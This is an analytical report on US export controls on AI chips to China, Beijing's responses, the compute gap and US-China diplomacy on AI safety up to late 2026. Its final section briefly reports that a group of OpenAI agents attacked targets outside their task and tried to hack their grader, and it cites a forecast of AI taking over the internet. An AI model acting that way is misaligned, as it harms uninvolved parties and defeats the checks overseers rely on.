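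The rule also covered chipmaking machines, because a ban on finished chips would have achieved little if China could make its own. It required American citizens and companies to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China, even if they did not know what the chips were for. Factories in China owned by American or allied companies, such as Samsung, got case-by-case review. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls on chipmaking machines in 2023.

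### Why the A100 needed a licence and the A800 did not

A chip needed a licence if it reached both of two limits:

score = (trillions of operations per second) × (bits per operation) ≥ 4,800

speed of its links to other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

The score accounts for the length of the numbers because a chip can do more operations a second on short numbers than on long ones. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers gets the same score as one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

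The A100 was Nvidia's main AI chip at the time. According to a data sheet from Nvidia (2021), it does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. It therefore exceeded the first limit by 4 per cent and exactly met the second.

Within weeks Nvidia had a version for China, the A800, which differed only in that its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* (2023). Its score was still 4,992, but its link speed fell below the second limit, so it needed no licence. In March 2023 Nvidia did the same with its next chip, the H100, and sold it in China as the H800 with links about half as fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Gimps H100 Hopper GPU to Sell as H800 to China*.

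Slow links matter because developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. But each A800 calculated as fast as an A100, and engineers can reduce the time chips spend waiting by dividing the work differently.

### The 2023 revision

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that BIS thought the China versions could train models nearly as well as the originals. A chip for data centres now needed a full licence if:

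score ≥ 4,800, or

score ≥ 1,600 and density ≥ 5.92

Density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying many weaker chips instead of a few strong ones, but a limit of 1,600 on the score alone would also have covered old chips that nobody was worried about. Density distinguishes modern chips from old ones because modern chips pack more performance into each square millimetre.

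The A800 reached both limits. Its score was 4,992 and its area, according to Nvidia, is 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.04. If Nvidia had slowed the chip by 6 per cent, it would have fallen below both limits. BIS had prepared for that with a lighter requirement, under which exporters had to notify officials before shipping chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

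Nvidia also designed its next chip for China, the H20, around these numbers. According to Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*, the H20 scored 2,368 with a density of 2.9, which put it below the lighter limits by 32 points and 0.3 respectively.

The H20 is poor for training models but good for running them. To produce each word, or part of a word, a chip has to read much of the model from memory, so memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. BIS had not limited memory speed, and the H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, about twice as much as an A100. If a model takes up 40 gigabytes, an H20 can read it 100 times a second and an A100 about 51 times, so a single user would get answers almost twice as fast from the H20, even though its score is less than half the A100's.

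The table shows the best Nvidia data-centre chip that a Chinese company could lawfully buy. The scores for the H800 and H200 come from Nvidia's published speeds.

| Period | Chip | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Until August 2022 | A100 | 4,992 |
| November 2022 to March 2023 | A800 | 4,992 |
| March to October 2023 | H800 | about 15,800 |
| Early 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 2,368 |
| April to July 2025 | L20 | 1,912 |
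| From August 2025 | H20, with a licence | 2,368 |
| From January 2026 | H200, with a licence | about 15,800 |

Six months after the first controls, Chinese companies could buy a chip that calculated three times as fast as the best one they had been able to buy before. The controls only began to have a real effect at the end of 2023, so the models that Chinese companies released in 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence of what happens when a country is cut off from good chips.

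### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 revision had also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries worldwide. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide but let close allies buy freely. China and other countries under an American arms embargo could have bought almost nothing, and most other countries would have had quotas. The rule also introduced the first export control on AI models themselves. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

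Nvidia and several governments objected, and on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The same day, it issued guidance on smuggling, the training of AI models for China and the use of China's own advanced chips (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). BIS suspected that these chips had been made in breach of American rules.

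Dropping the rule created a gap that officials took a year to close. Companies could no longer be sure whether a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, needed a licence, and some such subsidiaries may have bought Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips through this gap, according to Quartz (2026). On 31 May 2026, BIS declared that the 2023 licence requirement had been in force all along (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

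US policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, citing possible security flaws, which Nvidia denied.

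In December 2025 Trump allowed sales to China of the H200, which scores almost seven times as high as the H20, in return for a 25 per cent share of the sales for the US government. The formal rule took effect on 15 January 2026 and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to Baker McKenzie, the conditions include proof that American customers have enough chips, checks on the buyer and independent testing in the United States. Because the testing brings Taiwanese-made chips into the country, the government can collect its share as an import tariff. Chinese customs reportedly turned H200s away at first.

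Supporters of these sales argued that Chinese developers who depend on Nvidia's chips and software have less reason to buy from Huawei. Opponents replied that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand, so every H200 sold to China would add to the country's total compute. The opponents' argument is stronger as long as Chinese factories can sell every chip they make, but the supporters' argument becomes more important once those factories have spare capacity.

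### Overseas data centres

A company that cannot import a chip can rent time on one in another country. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out this gap in 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left it open for three years, until a rule addressing it took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which is an unusual arrangement.

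An exporter now needs a licence anywhere in the world if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as a total score of 12 million, counted across all data centres that work as one system. That corresponds to:

12,000,000 ÷ 4,992 = about 2,400 A100s

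12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H200s

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, trained its best-known base model on 2,048 H800s, which have a total score of about 32 million, or 2.7 times the limit. A Chinese laboratory could therefore still rent enough computing power from one provider for experiments and small products, but not for even a 2024-sized training run. It might split its work among several providers, though a single training run is hard to divide between data centres that have no fast connection.

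The rule gives data centres that already served large Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies, and formally abolishes most of the diffusion rule. The new rule depends heavily on what the exporter knows. An operator that hides its customers, or finds Chinese customers after the chips arrive, may be breaking the law, but the rule can be enforced only if someone detects the violation.

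### The chip bills

Congress has tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. Nvidia helped get one measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the 2025 defence bill. In July 2026 senators prepared to add three others to the next defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes the Chinese embassy as saying that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served nobody.

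| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more say over exports |
| Chip Security Act | Require ways to check that exported chips have not been diverted |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines for China |

The bills gained support in November, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his post over reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. American authorities suspect the former Megaspeed executive of spying for China, which Beijing denies. They also suspect Megaspeed of helping to smuggle chips to China, which the company denies. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies responded by trying to rent more Nvidia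 chips abroad before the rules tightened.

By 9 December the House's final version of the defence bill contained all three, and Congress was on course to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). It did not include a fourth proposal, on remote access. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending.

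Tracking chips would be harder than banning them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a critic without legal training, quotes a March 2026 version of the bill that gives officials up to a year to require tracking. They could choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman reasonably objects that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

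### China's counter-measures

China responded cautiously at first. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips. In August it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, and it later did the same for graphite and antimony. China refines about 98 per cent of the world's gallium, which is used in radar and fast electronics. Germanium is used in optical fibre and night-vision equipment. In December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

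AI processors are made of silicon and need little of these materials, so the bans had no obvious effect on American AI. Rare earths gave China more leverage. Within weeks of China restricting their export in April 2025, Ford had to close a factory in Chicago because it lacked rare-earth magnets.

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by organisations already on it. Ten days later China announced its rare-earth rules for goods made abroad. Washington then suspended its ownership rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). In exchange, China suspended its October measures and promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. China had made the United States suspend a new restriction within six weeks, which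 nothing it tried between 2018 and 2020 had done, but it had not forced Washington to lift the chip controls.

China is also moving to restrict exports of its own AI technology. On 16 October 2026 its Commerce Ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and developers who release models openly would get simpler licensing. China's most widely used models abroad are open ones, so the draft would protect the companies' main way of winning foreign users while letting officials stop particular transfers.

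### Washington restricts American models

In June 2026 the United States used export controls against a leading American AI developer. On 12 June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let the company restore them on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6. A presidential order in June had set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine new models and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Lawfare analysis concluded that the result was still a licensing system in practice.

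The only published export control written for models was in the diffusion rule, which the administration had refused to enforce and which BIS deleted in November. Developers therefore have no numerical limit, like the 4,800 limit for chips, that they can check before they build a model. The delay was short, at nineteen days, but the episode means that export controls can now hold back the leading American developers as well as Chinese ones.

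### China's shortage of compute

In early 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the large AI computing clusters in Epoch AI's data, and China had about 15 per cent. The data covered perhaps a fifth of the world's clusters at most, and Chinese owners have reason to hide theirs, so the fivefold gap is a rough estimate.

Chinese factories could not soon close the gap in AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions of more powerful ones. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025 estimated that Huawei's output would provide about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2 per cent in 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster. Other Chinese companies make AI chips too, but they compete for the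 same scarce factory lines and memory. Part of Huawei's early output relied on processors that TSMC had made for another customer and on foreign memory bought before the December 2024 ban.

Chinese companies also had stocks of A800s, H800s and H20s, they rented chips abroad, and some bought smuggled ones. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

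Leaders of Chinese AI laboratories have repeatedly said they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to a smaller training budget. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company taking the lead within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to chips abroad.

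These complaints about a shortage of chips should be discounted somewhat, because they give the speakers an excuse for being behind and an argument for subsidies. Tencent also told investors in May 2025 that it already had enough chips to train several more generations of models. But most of the complaints hurt the speakers' own reputations with customers and investors, and they are consistent with the estimates of chip supply.

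### DeepSeek and efficiency

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a version that reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's first reasoning model, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI still needed so many chips.

V3 has 671 billion parameters (learned numbers) but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word, known as a token. A standard estimate of the calculations needed to train a model is:

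operations = 6 × (parameters in use) × (tokens of training text)

For V3 this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model came out five months earlier and did about as well or worse on most tests. It used all 405 billion of its parameters on each of 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵, more than 11 times as much.

The company put the cost of the final training run alone at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. That figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips, so it isn't comparable to an American company's whole budget.

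Some of the savings were a direct response to the controls. Because the H800's links were slow, DeepSeek's engineers sent each token to no more than four servers and reserved part of every chip for managing communication. They would have had much less reason to do this with H100s. Other savings came from methods that developers everywhere were already improving. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and wants tighter controls, argued in January 2025 that V3 roughly matched American models from seven to ten months earlier, at about the cost expected after that much general progress. He has an interest in the conclusion, but his arithmetic is reasonable. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year.

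### Why a large shortage causes a short delay

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In December 2026 the best models with downloadable weights were Chinese, and they were still some months behind the best American models. The true gap is probably larger, since the leading American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released.

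It may seem odd that a country with a fifth of the compute is only months behind. But compute at the frontier has been growing so fast that even a large shortage is equivalent to a short time. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the compute in the largest training runs grew at least fourfold a year while efficiency improved threefold, so effective compute grew about twelvefold. If both countries share the same methods:

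delay in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth of effective compute)

| Follower's compute | Delay if effective compute grows 12-fold a year | Delay if it grows 4-fold |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 8 months | 14 months |
| One tenth | 11 months | 20 months |
| One twentieth | 14 months | 26 months |

The result for one fifth of American compute is close to the gap Epoch AI measured. The match may be partly luck, because a country's total compute is not the same as the size of its largest training run. The table is more useful for comparisons. If China had to rely entirely on domestic chips and had a twentieth of American compute, its delay would rise from about 8 months to about 14. Closing every leak in the controls might therefore delay China by another half a year, or longer if efficiency improved more slowly.

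The calculation assumes that Chinese laboratories learn new methods as soon as American ones do. In practice they learn some from papers and some by distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this on a large scale. If American companies stopped it, the delay would grow without any change in the supply of chips. Even a laboratory that matches a rival's model seven months later may lack the chips to serve as many customers or run as many experiments.

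Nobody can run a difference-in-differences test of whether the controls caused the delay, because there is no second China without controls. The delay was long in 2023, when Chinese companies could still buy H800s, and shortest around the release of R1, more than a year after those sales had ended. Experience, talent and the head start of American laboratories explain part of the delay, and stockpiles postponed the effect of the 2023 rule. Still, Chinese laboratories are short of compute, mainly because of the controls, and they name this shortage as their main constraint. The controls have most likely delayed China's best models by some months and held back their use in China by longer. They have also given Chinese chipmakers a protected market, whose benefit may come only in the 2030s.

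### Whether rivalry sped up the United States

American companies were already speeding up AI development for their own reasons. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, less than two months after the chip controls, so the spending boom and the sharpest phase of the rivalry began together, and their effects on the pace of AI are hard to separate. Comparing the amounts spent helps somewhat. The CHIPS Act's $52.7 billion is spread over several years and goes mostly to factories that will affect AI late, if at all. The largest American cloud and AI companies planned to invest more than $600 billion in 2026 alone, mainly to compete with each other.

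Rivalry with China did make the government more helpful. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, promised faster permits for data centres and power plants. The controls may also have given American buyers more chips. Nvidia could not meet demand for most of this period, so chips it did not sell to China could go to customers at home. Nvidia also lost revenue that could have paid for research, but its profits were so large that this probably made little difference.

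The clearest case of a Chinese company hurrying an American one came after the release of R1, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new competition invigorating and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. But he was reacting to a good product, and would probably have done the same if it had come from Google. AI companies were already racing each other for commercial reasons, and rivalry between the two states seems to have sped them up somewhat.

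### The pace of the frontier

Slowing China does not by itself slow the most advanced AI, because American companies have been leading its development. METR, a research group in California that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. By then the best public models had gone from completing tasks of about an hour to completing tasks of up to 27 hours, though METR had meanwhile switched to new and harder tasks.

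This acceleration took place while the controls were in force, so they didn't stop it, but it doesn't show how fast AI would have advanced without them. A more open world might have had more Chinese compute and more joint research, which would have sped up AI development. It might also have had less political support for building data centres quickly.

The controls may even have helped advance frontier AI through DeepSeek. Methods that make up for a shortage of chips limit how far a lead in hardware can grow into a lead in everything else. But DeepSeek published its methods, and an American laboratory with ten times the chips can use them to train a better model, so efforts to hold China back can also speed up American progress.

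## Rivalry and AI safety in practice, 2019 to 2026

The faster AI advances, the less time developers and governments have to find out how each new model behaves. Rivalry between the United States and China could make this worse. Politicians may refuse to regulate AI companies for fear that their country will fall behind. Researchers in the two countries may stop working together on safety. The two governments may also fail to agree on limits, or to check that the other side keeps to them. But rivalry could help if it gives the United States a large enough lead to slow down and still stay ahead.

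### China as an argument against regulation

American technology companies were already using China as an argument against regulation in 2018. That year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race rhetoric in 2018, later worked with Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and a fourth co-author to trace such claims through the industry's lobbying. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer, summarises their findings.

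In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for dangers before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the AI race with China, and the group's head warned that state AI laws would help China. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan and cited China in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

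Anthropic cites the US-China AI race to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia cites it to argue for selling chips abroad.

All this is good evidence of what companies argued, but it is much harder to tell whether the argument changed any law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but he said he did so because it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how risky their use was. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and New York adopted a similar one. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan to stop states from regulating AI, although its supporters had invoked China. The clearest evidence that the argument did influence policy is Trump's order of December 2025 against state AI laws, which he justified partly by a race with adversaries.

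Rivalry has also led to more government control over AI companies. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, because no federal safety law gave it that power.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors also dispute that China is racing towards AGI. Its main AI strategy, AI+, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The government also has not gathered the country's compute into one project, which a serious state effort would require. The second point is more persuasive, because a government can leave its real aims out of a published plan but can't easily hide a project of that size.

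The best reply is that a race can happen without the Chinese government's participation. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI, and a competitor a few months behind puts pressure on the leader whatever the competitor's government intends. Transformer discloses a connection to one side of the debate. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also supported research groups that helped shape Biden's chip controls.

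### What safety rules would cost

Even if China is racing, regulation affects the result only if it noticeably slows American companies. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the safety laws under discussion in 2025. Their main expense is testing whether a model could help someone attack infrastructure or build a biological weapon.

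Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run similar tests, spend $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company's testing and assumed that its next model would cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1 per cent to the cost. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for demands that might come later, such as outside audits.

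He put the American advantage in compute at ten to one, so rules that add 2 per cent to costs would reduce it to about 9.8 to one. The formula for converting a compute advantage into a delay shows how much time that is worth. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year:

lead without the rules = log(10) ÷ log(12) = 0.927 years

lead with the rules = log(9.8) ÷ log(12) = 0.919 years

| Change | US compute advantage | Lead | Time lost |
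|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to 1 | 11.1 months | – |
| Rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 to 1 | 11.0 months | 3 days |
| Rules add 10% | 9.1 to 1 | 10.7 months | 2 weeks |
| Large chip exports to China | 2 to 1 | 3.3 months | nearly 8 months |

The estimate is rough, since it rests on the opinions of unnamed insiders and a guess about training costs. But if Alexander were wrong by a factor of five, the rules would still cause a delay of only about two weeks. The last row uses his figure for what unrestricted chip sales might do, and he emphasizes the contrast. David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", has opposed safety regulation because of China while supporting chip sales to it.

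Sacks thinks the US lead over China in AI is too short to put at risk. In June 2026 he said that the lead was six to nine months and that the US could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Each lost day matters more when the lead is shorter, but three days is still a small part of six months.

A better reply to Alexander is that training costs are only part of the burden, as he concedes for laws about how people use AI. A law that Colorado passed in 2024, for example, would require a hospital or a small business to assess its AI tools for discrimination every year, and some might give up on AI instead. China hopes to win by applying AI widely, so such laws could matter more than safety tests. His estimate also omits laws that make developers wait, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in 2026.

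### Contact between safety researchers

The investigations that began in 2018 made many American scientists reluctant to work with Chinese partners, but the studies that found this did not look at AI safety separately. The evidence on safety research is mostly individual cases. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI regulation, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the new American AI plan, which opened by describing a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safeguards in China.

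Yet senior safety researchers from the two countries now meet more often than they did in 2017, when the Asilomar conference had one participant from a Chinese institution. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in England in October 2023 and continued in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval.

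The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had also met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. In April 2025, American and Chinese researchers met in Singapore and helped draw up a shared list of priorities for safety research.

These meetings produced statements that no government or company has to follow. The meetings also depend on famous scientists, who can take political risks that a doctoral student on a visa cannot. The proposed OMB rule on federal grants would also cover safety research with Tsinghua, where Yao works.

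The two sides can still learn some things from each other with less contact, because Western safety researchers publish many of their methods and Chinese developers publish the weights of many models. In 2025, an American government centre downloaded DeepSeek's models and tested them.

Some joint safety work may also be unwise. For example, sharing a test of whether a model can help design a pathogen may teach the other side how to design one. Researchers who studied in 2025 where geopolitical rivals could cooperate on technical safety thought shared testing procedures and ways to verify agreements were the most suitable subjects.

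### Agreements between governments

The record of diplomacy doesn't show a steady retreat from cooperation.

| Date | Agreement or meeting | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD principles on AI | Adopted | Endorsed a G20 version in June |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| May 2024 | Government talks in Geneva | Took part | Took part |
| November 2024 | Human control over nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
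| February 2025 | Statement of the Paris AI summit | Refused | Signed |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The OECD principles call for AI to be secure and safe throughout its life, but they are not binding. On the first day of the summit at Bletchley Park in England, China, 27 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that was more specific about advanced AI and warned of "catastrophic" harm. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China agreed with leading companies on government testing of new models.

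Biden and Xi agreed later that month to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president. The Geneva meeting is the most direct evidence that the technology conflict got in the way of safety talks. Even so, six months later Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither had wanted to hand those decisions to a machine, so neither gave up much by agreeing.

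Rivalry with China can't explain every refusal to sign an international statement on AI. In February 2025 the United States and its ally Britain both refused to sign a summit statement that China had signed. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The Trump administration objected to international rules on AI even when its allies wrote them.

That makes the Paris Call of 9 November 2026 an uncertain test. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies the day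 after the meeting, so the lists probably changed.

The companies that signed the call promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies also promised to share warnings about serious incidents, but they agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for doing so would help. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked means of enforcement. There are no common limits on risk, so a company can decide for itself when a model is safe enough.

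During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House announced the same agreement but called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two countries would keep competing but share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That would go well beyond the nuclear promise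 of 2024, but one official's description in an interview is weak evidence of a commitment. Just before the meeting, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Intense rivalry does not rule out serious agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war. But a limit on large AI training runs would be harder to verify. Each country could detect the other's atmospheric tests from far away, whereas a large training run looks much like any other work in a data centre.

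### Checking that the other side complies

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to enforce limits on training. AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that these copies matched the training records the developer had handed over. The chance of catching a secret training run is:

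1 − (1 − share of chips used secretly)^(number of chips inspected)

In an invented example, a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 2 per cent of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 200 chips at random, they have about a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of finding at least one used for the run. A small team could therefore check a very large stock of chips.

The method fails if the country uses chips it never declared, because inspectors can't sample what they don't know about. Export controls make this problem worse because they have created a smuggling trade, and a Chinese company that admitted to owning smuggled chips could lose its suppliers. But the location checks that Congress wants for exported chips could later help inspectors find undeclared chips.

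Smuggling is well documented, but no two governments have tried Shavit's proposal, which would require each side to admit inspectors or trust the other's hardware. Rivalry makes both harder, so agreements that need little checking, such as the incident channel, are much easier to reach than limits on training.

### A lead as a way to buy time

Amodei is the best-known supporter of using a lead in AI to gain time for safety work. In a long essay in January 2026, he argued that export controls would keep authoritarian governments from building powerful AI for some years. He thought democracies could use part of that time for safety and still build it first, while common rules kept their own companies from racing each other. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings.

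A lead over competitors has given an AI company time for safety work at least once. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, when no competitor had a model as good. But its lead was over other American companies, and the chip controls did not contribute to it.

Since then, competition among American companies has used up much of the time that a lead over China might have provided. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without similar protections. In February 2026 Anthropic itself dropped a promise to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind, partly because competitors had not made the same promise. By then the chip controls had been in force for more than three years. Amodei's argument therefore depends on common rules for American companies, which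 Congress has not passed.

The US lead may also be too short. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) estimates that "an extra year or two" of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. But Chinese models were only about seven months behind on average, and closing every leak in the chip controls might add another six months. Even then, the United States would have to use up its entire lead to gain about one year, leaving it level with China. To get two years, it would need China to slow down as well.

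Amodei accepts this, and wants Washington to seek an agreement with China while keeping the export controls. Critics fear that the controls will make China unwilling to cooperate. China complained about them in Geneva in 2024, but agreed to the AI dialogue and incident channel in 2026 while the main controls on chips and chipmaking machines were still in place. It has not yet accepted any limit on its AI development, so it is still unclear whether the two policies are compatible.

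### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei followed with his own plan in September. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, and he gave two reasons for changing his mind since then.

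One was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors. The other was that a large group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He warned that a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Unlike the attacks, this is a forecast, and it comes from someone who sells AI models.

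Amodei's plan had three parts. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, democratic countries would set common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

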